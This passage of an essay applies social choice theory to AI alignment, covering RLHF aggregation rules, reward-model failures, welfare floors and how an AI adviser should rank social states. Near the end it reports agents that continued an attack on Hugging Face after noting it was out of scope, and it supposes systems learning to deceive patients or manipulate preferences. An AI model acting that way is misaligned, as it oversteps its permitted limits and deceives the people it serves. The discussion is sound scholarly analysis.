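- Let *f*(*t*) be the average over *z* of σ(*t* − *r*(*z*)). The function *f* is the same for every answer, and it rises with *t* because σ does.
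- Since Borda(*y*) = *f*(*r*(*y*)), one answer has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward.

The equation in the second step goes back to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank *a* first, *b* second and *c* third, while 40 per cent rank *b* first, *c* second and *a* third.

| Answer | Share preferring it to *a* | Share preferring it to *b* | Share preferring it to *c* | Borda score |
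|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| *b* | 0.4 | – | 1 | 0.7 |
| *c* | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

(These scores leave out comparisons of an answer with itself. Counting those as ties would change the numbers but not their order.)

Answer *b* wins, although a majority prefers *a*. If we solve the equation in the second step and set the reward of *c* at 0, *a* gets about 1.24 and *b* about 1.55. The fitted model then predicts that 58 per cent of annotators prefer *b* to *a*, but only 40 per cent do. More data wouldn't correct this, because no three scores can reproduce all the shares in the table. If developers drop *c* from the sample, *a* beats *b* by 0.6 to 0.4. Nobody has changed their mind about *a* and *b*, so the rule violates Arrow's independence condition.

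Choosing *b* can be defended because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40 per cent rank *a* last. Borda's rule tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over divisive ones, though critics complain that this rewards blandness. But *b* wins only because the sample includes *c*, which may be there only because a language model happened to generate it.

Seemingly routine data processing can also change the rule. Many developers keep the majority's choice for each pair but discard the size of the majority. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the reward then ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. Answer *a* wins both of its contests, so it now comes first.

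The third stage of training can magnify small differences in reward. In theory, the best result under the usual penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β sets how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. If *a* and *b* were equally likely at first, *b* becomes about 1.4 times as likely as *a* when β is 1, and about 21 times as likely when β is 10. Training can therefore almost eliminate *a*, the answer that most annotators prefer, because of a lead that *b* has only when *c* is present.

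### Near-duplicates

If answer *c* were just *b* with a spelling mistake, everyone would rank it just below *b*, as in the example, and adding it would still move *b* from second place to first. Duplicates can also help *a*. If the sample contains four versions of *a* that annotators can't tell apart, plus *b* and *c*, each version of *a* scores 0.54 and *b* scores 0.52. Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so a ranking can depend on how often each idea happened to appear in the sample.

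Ariel Procaccia and colleagues have proposed a remedy that treats possible answers as points in a space where similar answers lie close together. Each sampled answer gets a weight equal to the share of the space nearer to it than to any other sampled answer. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the weights of both its answers. Near-duplicates therefore share roughly the weight one would have alone. With an extra term that discourages extreme rewards, adding a near-duplicate hardly changes the rewards of the other answers.

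The method still requires someone to decide which answers are similar. "Build the dam" and "Build the dam, but compensate the village" might count as similar if similarity is measured by wording, though the villagers would care a great deal about the difference.

### When the reward ignores unanimity

A practical reward model must score answers that no annotator has seen, so it can't treat every answer separately. One simple design describes each answer by a list of numbers, called features, and adds them up with fixed weights to get a score. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a model of this kind can score one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. Borda's rule never does this, so the failure comes from restricting rewards to weighted sums of features.

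Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the problem using an example with one annotator. The following numbers fit their example. The annotator's own score for an answer is its second feature plus 0.1 times its first.

| Answer | First feature | Second feature | Annotator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| *b* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
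| *c* | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

The annotator ranks *a* first, *c* second and *b* third. Suppose the reward model must choose two weights whose squares add up to 1. Answer *a* appears in two of the three comparisons and differs from the other answers mainly in the first feature, so the best fit puts almost all the weight on that feature. The model then gives *c* a reward slightly below 0 and ranks it under *b*, contradicting the only annotator it was meant to represent. With several annotators, an explicit limit on the weights isn't necessary, because disagreement between them penalises large weights in much the same way.

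More flexible reward models don't fully remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for some small neural networks. They also find that, under suitable assumptions, simple weighted rewards respect unanimity if the data are ideal, meaning that answers differ in every direction equally often and always by the same amount. Even then, the reward can contradict a consistent majority ranking.

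These proofs rely on specially built cases, so we can't infer from them how often a large commercial reward model overrides a unanimous preference. Large groups of annotators rarely agree completely anyway. Hollender and Kraiczy are more concerned with training in which the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty. One answer can easily be better than another on all of them, and giving the better answer the lower reward would be hard to justify.

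### Learning without a score

Giving each answer a single score imposes a transitive ranking, but the underlying preferences may not be transitive. The residents' majority preferences over the library, the market and the park, for example, form a cycle.

Nash learning from human feedback does not use scores. It sets up a game in which two versions of a language model each produce an answer. Each version's payoff is the share of people who prefer its answer to the other's. Training aims for a version that no rival can beat on average. For one question with a fixed list of answers, and without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the solution is what social choice theorists call a maximal lottery. Applied to the vacant plot, it recommends the library, the market and the park each a third of the time, and no other recommendation can beat it on average.

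If one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always selects it. In the earlier example, the lottery picks *a* whether or not *c* is in the sample, so it avoids one objection to Borda's rule. But the 40 per cent of annotators who rank *a* last then have no influence on the outcome. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies of an answer don't affect the lottery, but near-copies can.

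Random choice may be a fair way to share influence over thousands of conversations. It is less suitable for judging which building would be best for the town, because the town has only one plot and someone who asks doesn't want an answer that changes from day to day.

### What comparisons leave out about welfare

All these methods start from data that contain little information about how much people care. When everyone picks the answer that is better for them, the comparisons, like the kindergarten children's rankings, don't show whether a minority has far more at stake. Training can therefore favour an answer that gives lower average welfare.

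Halpern and colleagues describe a measure of the resulting loss called distortion, which is the highest average welfare possible divided by the average welfare a method delivers, in the worst case consistent with the data. Paul Gölz and colleagues calculated it for people whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, where a number η measures how reliably they pick the answer that is better for them. If each person makes one comparison and η is large, no method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. Nash learning achieves this bound, while RLHF without the drift penalty has a distortion of at least about η, and possibly much more. When η is 20, even the best method can guarantee only about a tenth of the achievable welfare. Actual losses may be far smaller than in these worst cases.

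If each person makes only one comparison, developers can't distinguish a population that is indifferent from one split evenly between two passionate camps, because both produce a 50–50 split in the answers. Under some assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out what kinds of people there are and how common each kind is. Developers could then choose between adding up welfare and giving priority to the worst off, instead of accepting whatever rule is built into the fitting procedure.

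### Setting a floor under each person's welfare

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) develop a method that applies once developers have estimated each person's preferences separately. They describe options by their features and assume that person *n*'s utility is a sum of these features with personal weights θₙ. They summarise everything a system does in one list of numbers, its impact ψ. For each choice between two options that the system will face, they subtract ½ from its chance of picking the first option and multiply the result by the difference in features between the two. The average of these products is ψ.

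Person *n*'s welfare, relative to a system that picks at random, is then θₙ·ψ, the sum of each entry of θₙ times the matching entry of ψ. Total welfare is linear in ψ, though not in the system's internal parameters, and the possible values of ψ form a convex shape with flat sides. Finding the best system is therefore a linear optimisation problem, of a kind computers solve routinely. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding up utilities.

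They can also set a floor *bₙ* on each person's welfare by adding the condition θₙ·ψ ≥ *bₙ*, and the problem remains linear. Suppose a system makes two kinds of decision for the town, equally often. In the first, it chooses between states A and B, and picking B adds 4 to Rosa's welfare, adds 1 to Sunil's and takes 4 from Tess's. In the second, the better option adds 1 to Rosa's welfare, 1 to Sunil's and 2 to Tess's, and the system always picks it.

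| | How often the system picks B | Rosa | Sunil | Tess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | Always | 1.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.25 |
| Floor of 0 for everyone | 75 per cent of the time | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0 | 1.125 |

With the floor, the town loses 0.125 units, but Tess is protected from doing worse than under random choice. The floor works like raising the weight of her welfare from 1 to 1.25, the point at which A and B tie. In general, anyone who would otherwise fall below their floor gets extra weight. Developers can also set a floor for a group, using the group's average preferences. A floor limits how badly people fare but, unlike a side constraint, doesn't forbid any particular kind of act.

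Wojtowicz and colleagues tested several methods on people's choices in four areas. One method, the random dictatorship, settles each question as a randomly chosen participant would. Nobody can gain from it by misreporting their preferences, but it ignores how strongly people feel. They compared its total welfare with the highest possible total:

| Data set | What people compared | Average gap between majority and minority | Welfare lost |
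|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Two patients who need a kidney | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | Two answers from a language model | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food rescue | Two recipients of donated food | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | Two groups, one of which a vehicle will hit | 0.41 | 41.8% |

A gap of 0.66 means that people split 83 to 17 on average. The more people disagree, the more welfare the random dictatorship loses. RLHF produces the same results if everyone answers consistently, everyone is equally likely to label each question, and the system picks each option as often as the fitted scores predict. Training that pushes hard towards the highest score, as in the example with *a* and *b*, produces different results.

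In the Community Alignment data, with 2,387 annotators, RLHF, random dictatorship and maximising total welfare each left some people worse off than random choice would have. Setting minimum welfare levels for individuals prevented this but lowered average welfare, and stricter minimums lowered it further. The loss came from a small number of people whose minimums were hard to meet.

The fitted preferences predicted 87.8 per cent of held-out choices about kidneys but only 60.1 per cent of those in the Moral Machine data, where guessing would get about half right. The Bradley–Terry formula estimates the strength of a preference from how consistent a person's answers are, so someone who always gives the same answer gets larger utilities than someone who wavers. The consistent person then counts for more in the total, even if the only difference is that they read the questions more carefully.

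A more basic problem with calling these numbers welfare is that the participants in the kidney study were not the patients. They chose between patients described by features such as years of life gained and years spent waiting. A participant's "welfare" measures how well the system's decisions match their opinion about who should get a kidney. The patients' welfare counts only as far as participants care about it, and a floor that protects every participant from harm does not protect the patients.

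### Systems that divide things among people

Some AI systems allocate resources. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews auctions that researchers have designed with machine learning. One neural network uses the bids to decide who gets what, and another sets the payments. Training rewards revenue and penalises "regret", the most that a bidder could gain by misreporting what the goods are worth to him. The resulting auctions match the known best design for selling one item, and outperform strong alternatives in some cases where nobody knows the best design. But training can miss some profitable misreports, so the true regret may be higher than the measured regret. These auctions also aggregate what people will pay, so a rich bidder with a passing wish for an item can outbid a poor bidder who needs it.

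The AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues described in *Science Advances* in 2022, simulates an economy in which workers gather materials, trade and build houses, while a planner sets income tax rates. Both the workers and the planner learn by trial and error. One version of the planner maximises productivity multiplied by an index of equality. In an early report, the researchers said that its taxes improved the trade-off between the two by 16 per cent over a well-known formula from tax economics. The planner compares whole states of the economy by a standard that the researchers chose. Their experiments can show how to score higher on that standard, but not that a society should adopt it.

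Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind, also in 2022, let people choose the standard by voting. Groups of four players started with unequal sums of money and decided how much to put into a common fund, which grew and was then divided among them under some rule. The researchers trained a system to design a rule that players would vote for. Its rule took account of players' contributions relative to what they had, and it won majorities against rules the researchers chose for comparison. The players had experienced both of the rules they voted on, so their votes are better evidence about social arrangements than an annotator's choice between two paragraphs. But a majority vote doesn't show how much the outvoted players lost, and the game involved only small payments.

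More recent studies examine the choices of language models themselves. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models which of two described outcomes they preferred and fitted utilities to the answers, much as developers fit a reward model to annotators' choices. A single utility scale fitted the choices of larger models better. The utilities for OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan. Hadi Hosseini and Samarth Khanna, also in 2025, asked language models to divide goods among people. The models' divisions often differed from those that people prefer, and the models were poor at using money to even out unequal shares.

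Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies, so the exact figures may no longer apply. It is also unclear whether a ratio of ten to one would guide a model's behaviour outside such a test. A forced choice produces an answer even when there is no settled view behind it, and small, steady biases in how a model answers can produce large ratios. Still, RLHF does not require anyone to examine these trade-offs before a model goes into use.

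### A choice of answers and a choice of states

Even when annotators choose carefully and sincerely, they are comparing answers, not social states. Suppose the town asks a chatbot whether to move from A to B, and one answer argues clearly for B while another makes a muddled case for A. An annotator who thinks A is the better state may still choose the answer for B because it is better written. The reward model then learns to give a high score to a recommendation that she rejects.

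People affected by an answer may also have no part in rating it. If Rosa asks for help persuading the council to adopt B, she and every annotator may prefer the more persuasive draft, while Tess, who would lose 4 units under B, never sees the drafts. Their unanimous preference is no evidence that B is better for everyone, so the Pareto principle doesn't support B. Asking directly about outcomes, as Mazeika and colleagues did, comes closer to the right question, but a one-line description of an outcome leaves out most of a social state.

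*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that the order of events also matters when a system acts over a long period. Its example concerns one agent torn between work and play, but the same numbers can describe two people. Suppose a robot spends each day working for either Rosa or Sunil. Rosa values a day's work at 0.5, and each later day half as much as the day before. Sunil values a day's work at 0.3, and each later day nine tenths as much as the day before.

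| Plan | Combined value today |
|---|---|
| Rosa every day | 1.00 |
| Sunil every day | 3.00 |
| Rosa today, then Sunil every day | 3.20 |
| Rosa for two days, then Sunil every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to work for Rosa today and for Sunil from tomorrow on. But if the robot repeats the calculation every day, it gets the same result each time and works for Rosa that day. It therefore never works for Sunil, which is the worst of the four plans.

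Pitis proves in general that when people discount the future at different rates, no combined reward based only on the current situation can satisfy all of the expected utility axioms, Pareto indifference and consistency over time. The robot can keep to the best plan only if Rosa's weight falls relative to Sunil's as the days pass, so its reward has to depend on what has already happened.

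## Does an AI system that judges a society need criteria beyond individual welfare?

Pitis's robot has to keep track of the past just to divide its time sensibly between two people. Suppose the town council gives an AI system a bigger job, which is to say which of the states A to D is best and help bring it about. Whether the system needs criteria beyond individual welfare depends on which of four questions the council has in mind:

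- Value: does anything besides the residents' welfare make the town better or worse?
- Evidence: should the system check whether officials respect people's rights and whether the courts work, because it can't measure welfare well?
- Limits: should some actions be off limits to the system, whatever it concludes about the results?
- Authority: who should decide what the system counts as better?

A yes to one of these questions doesn't imply a yes to another. A utilitarian, who says no to the first, can still want the system to look for opened letters as a sign of fear that surveys miss. She can also forbid the system to open letters itself, because it might be wrong about the benefits. Someone who thinks privacy has value of its own may want no such limit, and may tell the system to open one letter to prevent five others from being opened. If the council had a perfect welfare meter, it would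 need no other evidence about how well people's lives were going, but its members could still think C worse than A. None of these views determines who should decide.

We can separate value from evidence by asking whether the letters would still matter to the council if it knew everyone's exact welfare. Suppose it doesn't know this, and a survey puts each resident's welfare in D at 6.1. In other towns, residents overstated their welfare by 0.2 on average when officials were opening letters, perhaps because they were afraid to complain. A utilitarian system should then estimate D's total at 3 × 5.9 = 17.7, which is below A's 18. It ranks A above D because of the letters, but would stop relying on them if someone found a better way to measure welfare.

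### Preferences are poor evidence of welfare

Many objections to current AI training methods concern the data. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of preference that developers often treat as the same. Welfare preferences concern a person's own life. All-things-considered preferences also take account of morality, the law and other people. Elicited preferences are whatever answers developers collect. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that could write copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The answers may be a fair guide to users' immediate enjoyment, but they don't show whether users think such a model should exist or what copyright holders would lose.

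Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. One justification is that mutual respect requires taking their claims seriously. Another is that everyone might prefer a policy of vetoes once they understood its benefits and drawbacks. A welfarist can accept the veto for the second reason, so the example doesn't show that anything besides welfare has value.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that people's actual preferences are often bad. They cite UNICEF's estimates that about 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30 per cent of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they suggest that what people do is a poor guide even to what they believe. The obvious objection to hitting children, however, is that it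 harms them, so a judge who counted the children's welfare properly could condemn it without any further criterion.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to institutions. The "stack" is AI systems and the companies, markets and governments around them, and each layer tends to pass on a cruder measure of what people want. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes a platform's count of daily users, and then quarterly revenue. In education, political pressure focuses attention on test scores, and nobody states the goal of producing creative or well-rounded citizens. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems and institutions to use "thick models of value" instead. These would record why people hold a value and how it relates to their other values, so that a system could tell a value from an addiction or a passing fashion.

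This is a good reason to examine institutions as well as survey answers, since a platform can meet all its targets while its users' lives get worse. But a welfarist can already object to compulsive scrolling because it makes people worse off. Edelman and colleagues also want better ways to represent collective goods such as trust and democratic participation. As with Taylor's shared language, though, the value of these goods may consist entirely of benefits to individuals.

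### Well-aligned parts, badly functioning whole

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that systems which each behave as intended can still produce a bad result together. Suppose each of three residents has an assistant that can flood the council with applications. Flooding gains the user 1 unit of welfare, but it slows the council down, which lowers every resident's welfare by 0.5. Each resident therefore ends up 0.5 better off by flooding, whatever the others do. But if all three flood, each gains 1 and loses 1.5, so everyone is worse off than if nobody had, even though every assistant served its user faithfully.

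Großmann cites experiments that are consistent with his claim. In one, researchers compared single systems with groups of systems, all built from models trained to follow the constitution of Anthropic's Claude, a written statement of principles. The groups were better at achieving business goals but did worse on ethical criteria. He concedes that none of these studies establishes that the individual systems were perfectly aligned, so they don't prove his claim. They do show that testing systems one at a time isn't enough.

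Feedback can cause similar trouble with a single system. Großmann describes a 2018 study of predictive policing software. The software sends more police to an area, they observe more crime there, and the software responds by sending still more. This can run out of control even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go.

Someone has to assess the state of the whole society, but this doesn't mean that the whole has value of its own. In the flooding example, adding up everyone's welfare is enough to reveal the problem, because each flood adds 1 to the total and takes away 1.5. A system that looked only at its own user's welfare would miss the problem.

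### When the system changes what people want

An adviser that talks to the residents every day may also change their preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people form many of their preferences through the tools they use and the people they meet, rather than bringing fixed preferences to each choice. Any system that measures welfare by how far people get what they want can therefore raise its score by changing what they want. If the woman whose letters someone opens wants privacy, the system can either stop the practice or persuade her not to mind.

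Forbidding all influence would go too far. Kanwal and Tran point out that moral education and public health campaigns are meant to change what people want. They also describe an experiment in which automated agents encouraged particular pairs of people in a network to cooperate, and overall cooperation rose. They would allow an AI system to influence preferences if people are accurately informed and endorse the changes on reflection, and if safeguards limit manipulation. But a persuasive system can also produce the endorsement, so the council should not accept residents' approval as evidence of a system's success if that system produced the approval.

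A welfarist can avoid part of this problem by not equating welfare with getting what one wants. If privacy, health and friendship are good for people in themselves, persuading someone to want less of them doesn't make her better off. The council may still want a rule against manipulation, because even a system with the right theory of welfare could manipulate people for their own good.

### The case for welfare alone

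Harsanyi's theorem provides the most direct argument against adding criteria. An online essay, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies it to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the idea that a powerful AI system should do what humanity would endorse on reflection. The essay argues that the system must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, because any other rule could lead it to choose something worse for everyone. On this view, equality matters only because people are averse to risk, which their utilities already reflect.

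A comment on the essay gives an example of a well-meant adjustment going wrong. Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, and Bob values them at 100 and 150. Both would rather have the cure for breast cancer. For each cure, a planner decides to double the weight given to the person more likely to get that disease.

| Cure | Alice | Bob | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
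| Prostate cancer | 10 | 2 × 100 = 200 | 210 |
| Breast cancer | 2 × 15 = 30 | 150 | 180 |

The planner funds the cure that Alice and Bob both want less. This is a problem for Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal that developers rely more on the people most affected when collecting judgements about harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that affected people often know more about the harm. In that case the planner should use what Alice and Bob know to improve the four figures, and then add up the figures with constant weights.

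The essay's warning about equality is less serious than it sounds, because "worse for everyone" can mean either a worse prospect for everyone or a worse outcome for everyone. The egalitarian who preferred 4.9 each to a coin toss for 10 or nothing chose a slightly worse prospect for both people, but the toss would have left one of them with nothing. A judge who ranks A above D, however, prefers a state in which everyone is certain to have less. The argument is therefore stronger against valuing privacy for its own sake than against valuing equality.

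The essay also assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences. Its author acknowledges that a system without this restriction could have an incentive to create, destroy or modify people to get a more favourable total. So the theorem doesn't help a council decide which preferences to count when its adviser has changed them.

Another reply to the critics is that we need only a better theory of welfare. Edelman and colleagues doubt that we can get one by correcting mistakes in people's preferences, because we would have to decide what counts as full information and which conditions, such as addiction, disqualify a choice, and we can't decide that from preferences alone. This is a good objection to inferring welfare from people's choices. But a welfarist can make value judgements about what is good for people, for instance by measuring welfare by the real opportunities they have. A better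 theory of this kind would deal with most of the cases above, but not the opened letters, because the numbers in that example already include everything that counts as welfare under the correct theory.

### Limits on the system's own conduct

Kazeev and Phan propose a "floor" that no preference may override. The system aims for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem. It must do so accurately, honestly and lawfully, even when breaking one of these constraints would solve the problem better. If no helpful answer meets all the constraints, the system can refuse.

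Their best example is lying for someone's benefit. Exaggerating how well a treatment works may persuade patients to keep taking it, so a system that developers graded only on patients' health could learn to deceive them for their own good. Giving honesty some weight in the grade wouldn't rule this out, because a large enough benefit would outweigh it. Kazeev and Phan would let the system choose what to emphasise, as an honest doctor does, but not make things up. Similarly, it could draft a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial.

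The floor restricts how the system behaves but leaves most comparisons of societies open. Kazeev and Phan say that people can reasonably disagree about trade-offs such as growth versus conservation, so a system could satisfy the floor and recommend either A or B. Lawfulness also gives people only limited protection, because Kazeev and Phan define the rule of law by how predictably and impartially officials apply the rules. A town could impartially apply a law that lets the postmaster open everyone's letters. They treat unjust laws as a separate problem and don't require the system to carry out every lawful request.

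AI developers have published principles for their systems, such as Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Edelman and colleagues object that plain text leaves too much open to interpretation. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" might mean giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas.

A principle's wording also determines whether it restricts the system's actions or gives it an outcome to promote. "Be harmless" could mean that the system must not cause harm, or that it should reduce harm wherever it can. "Never help anyone open another person's letters" is a side constraint, while "Keep the number of opened letters as low as possible" is a goal. The floor is a set of side constraints, since a system must not fabricate evidence or help with bribes but has no duty to go out and stop corruption. For a system that advises many people, a restriction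 is usually safer because it doesn't give the system a reason to interfere in matters nobody has asked it about.

Writing a limit down doesn't ensure that a system will respect it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that reinforcement learning trains systems to maximise a reward, which suits utilitarian theories better than theories of rights. Training methods that add constraints tend to satisfy those constraints only approximately. Großmann quotes METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, from its investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. One agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but carried on, partly because other agents were doing the same.

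### Who sets the criteria?

Gabriel thinks that because people disagree about morality, the main task is to find fair principles they can all endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true moral theory and build it into machines. He also distinguishes a minimalist aim of tying AI to some plausible set of values and avoiding unsafe outcomes from a maximalist aim of finding the best set of values for a whole society. A system that ranks social states is closer to the maximalist aim, where agreement is hardest to reach.

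Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would avoid the need for an agreed ranking by having the people affected negotiate standards for each role that an AI system fills, much as self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant, for example, admits that some options are hard to compare and helps the user make an informed choice. An adviser to the council could follow this standard by explaining that B takes 4 units from Tess and gives 5 to the others, then letting the council decide. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, gives a reason to keep roles separate. If developers pooled everyone's answers, they could lose the differences between nurses, who may focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, and doctors, who may focus on accurate diagnosis.

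*Alignment is social*, the abstract of a talk at the machine learning conference ICML, supports this approach. It claims that human societies get self-interested people to behave well through institutions that classify actions as acceptable or unacceptable, without first averaging everyone's preferences. It proposes that juries oversee how AI models behave.

People may not agree on standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers could use standards people would agree to hypothetically, or let each group run its own system where this has little effect on others. Separate systems wouldn't help the town, because the whole town has to end up in one state. Hypothetical agreement also has less authority than actual agreement. Gibbard's rule had the same problem when it presumed that people had waived their rights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more convincingly that people will find it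 easier to agree on some rules of conduct than on a way to rank every outcome. This is plausible, and it means a council could set limits on its adviser without first agreeing on what makes a town good.

Kazeev and Phan worry that people who accept corruption might negotiate standards that permit it. They cite surveys in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe on duty is never justifiable. They defend their own floor of non-negotiable standards by arguing that each part has an external benchmark. For example, we can check accuracy against the facts and competence against results. A benchmark lets us tell whether a system meets a standard, but it doesn't show that the standard should take priority. We can also measure income equality, but few people would conclude from this that equality is non-negotiable. Kazeev and Phan admit that their choice of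 benchmarks belongs to a particular tradition, and propose publishing the floor in successive versions that anyone may challenge.

Edelman and colleagues say that their approach imposes no particular vision of a good life. In their method, moral graph elicitation, a language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what they would pay attention to in responding, and turns slogans such as "pro-life" into values such as connecting the choice to her own faith and conscience. Participants then judge which of two values it would be wiser to follow in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is good evidence that people would accept the procedure, but not that it identifies what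 makes a society better. The designers also decided in advance what counts as a value, excluding slogans and purely instrumental aims. This restriction is modest, but it gives them some influence over the result.

Letting residents choose the criteria brings back the problem of aggregation. Suppose the council asks how much to subtract from total welfare for opened letters, and the three residents answer 0, 0.2 and 1. D ranks above A if the penalty is below 0.3. The median answer is 0.2, which puts D first, and the average is 0.4, which puts A first. Someone has to choose between the median and the average before the residents' answers can determine the ranking.

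Critics of social ideals fear that whoever controls the system will impose a contested vision in society's name. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of a "tyranny of creator values" if a single system tries to optimise for all of humanity. But the system they describe would maximise people's combined preferences, so dropping social ideals doesn't remove the danger. A developer who picks a theory of welfare and decides how to compare Rosa's gains with Tess's losses also imposes a contested view. Still, Tess can correct mistaken claims about her own life.

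### Three judges

The council might use any of three systems. The sum judge adds up welfare. The constrained judge also adds up welfare but never opens letters. The privacy judge adds up welfare and subtracts 0.5 if anyone opens letters.

| Judge | A | B | C | D | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 18 | 19 | 18 | 18.3 | B, D, then A and C tied |
| Constrained | 18 | 19 | 18 | 18.3 | B, D, then A and C tied |
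| Privacy | 18 | 19 | 17.5 | 17.8 | B, A, D, C |

All three rank B first, even though Tess's welfare there is 2. If the privacy judge also subtracted a quarter of the welfare gap between the best-off and worst-off people, B's score would fall to 17 and B would come last. But a welfarist could make that deduction too.

The sum judge and the constrained judge rank the states identically. They differ only when they have to act. Suppose B is unavailable, and the system faces one of these choices:

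| Choice | Sum | Constrained | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town is in A, and opening letters would move it to D | Opens them | Refuses | Refuses |
| Someone else's letter-opening has put the town in D, and the system could stop it and return the town to A | Lets it continue | Lets it continue | Stops it |
| The town is in A, and opening letters would give everyone 6.2 | Opens them | Refuses | Opens them |

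In the last case the total is 18.6, or 18.1 after the privacy judge's deduction, which is still more than A's 18. The privacy judge therefore protects letters from other people but will open them itself if the benefit is large enough. The constrained judge never opens a letter, but does nothing about a postmaster who opens them. If a council tested its adviser only by asking it to rank societies, it couldn't tell the constrained judge from the sum judge, and might not find out which one it had until the system had access to the mail.
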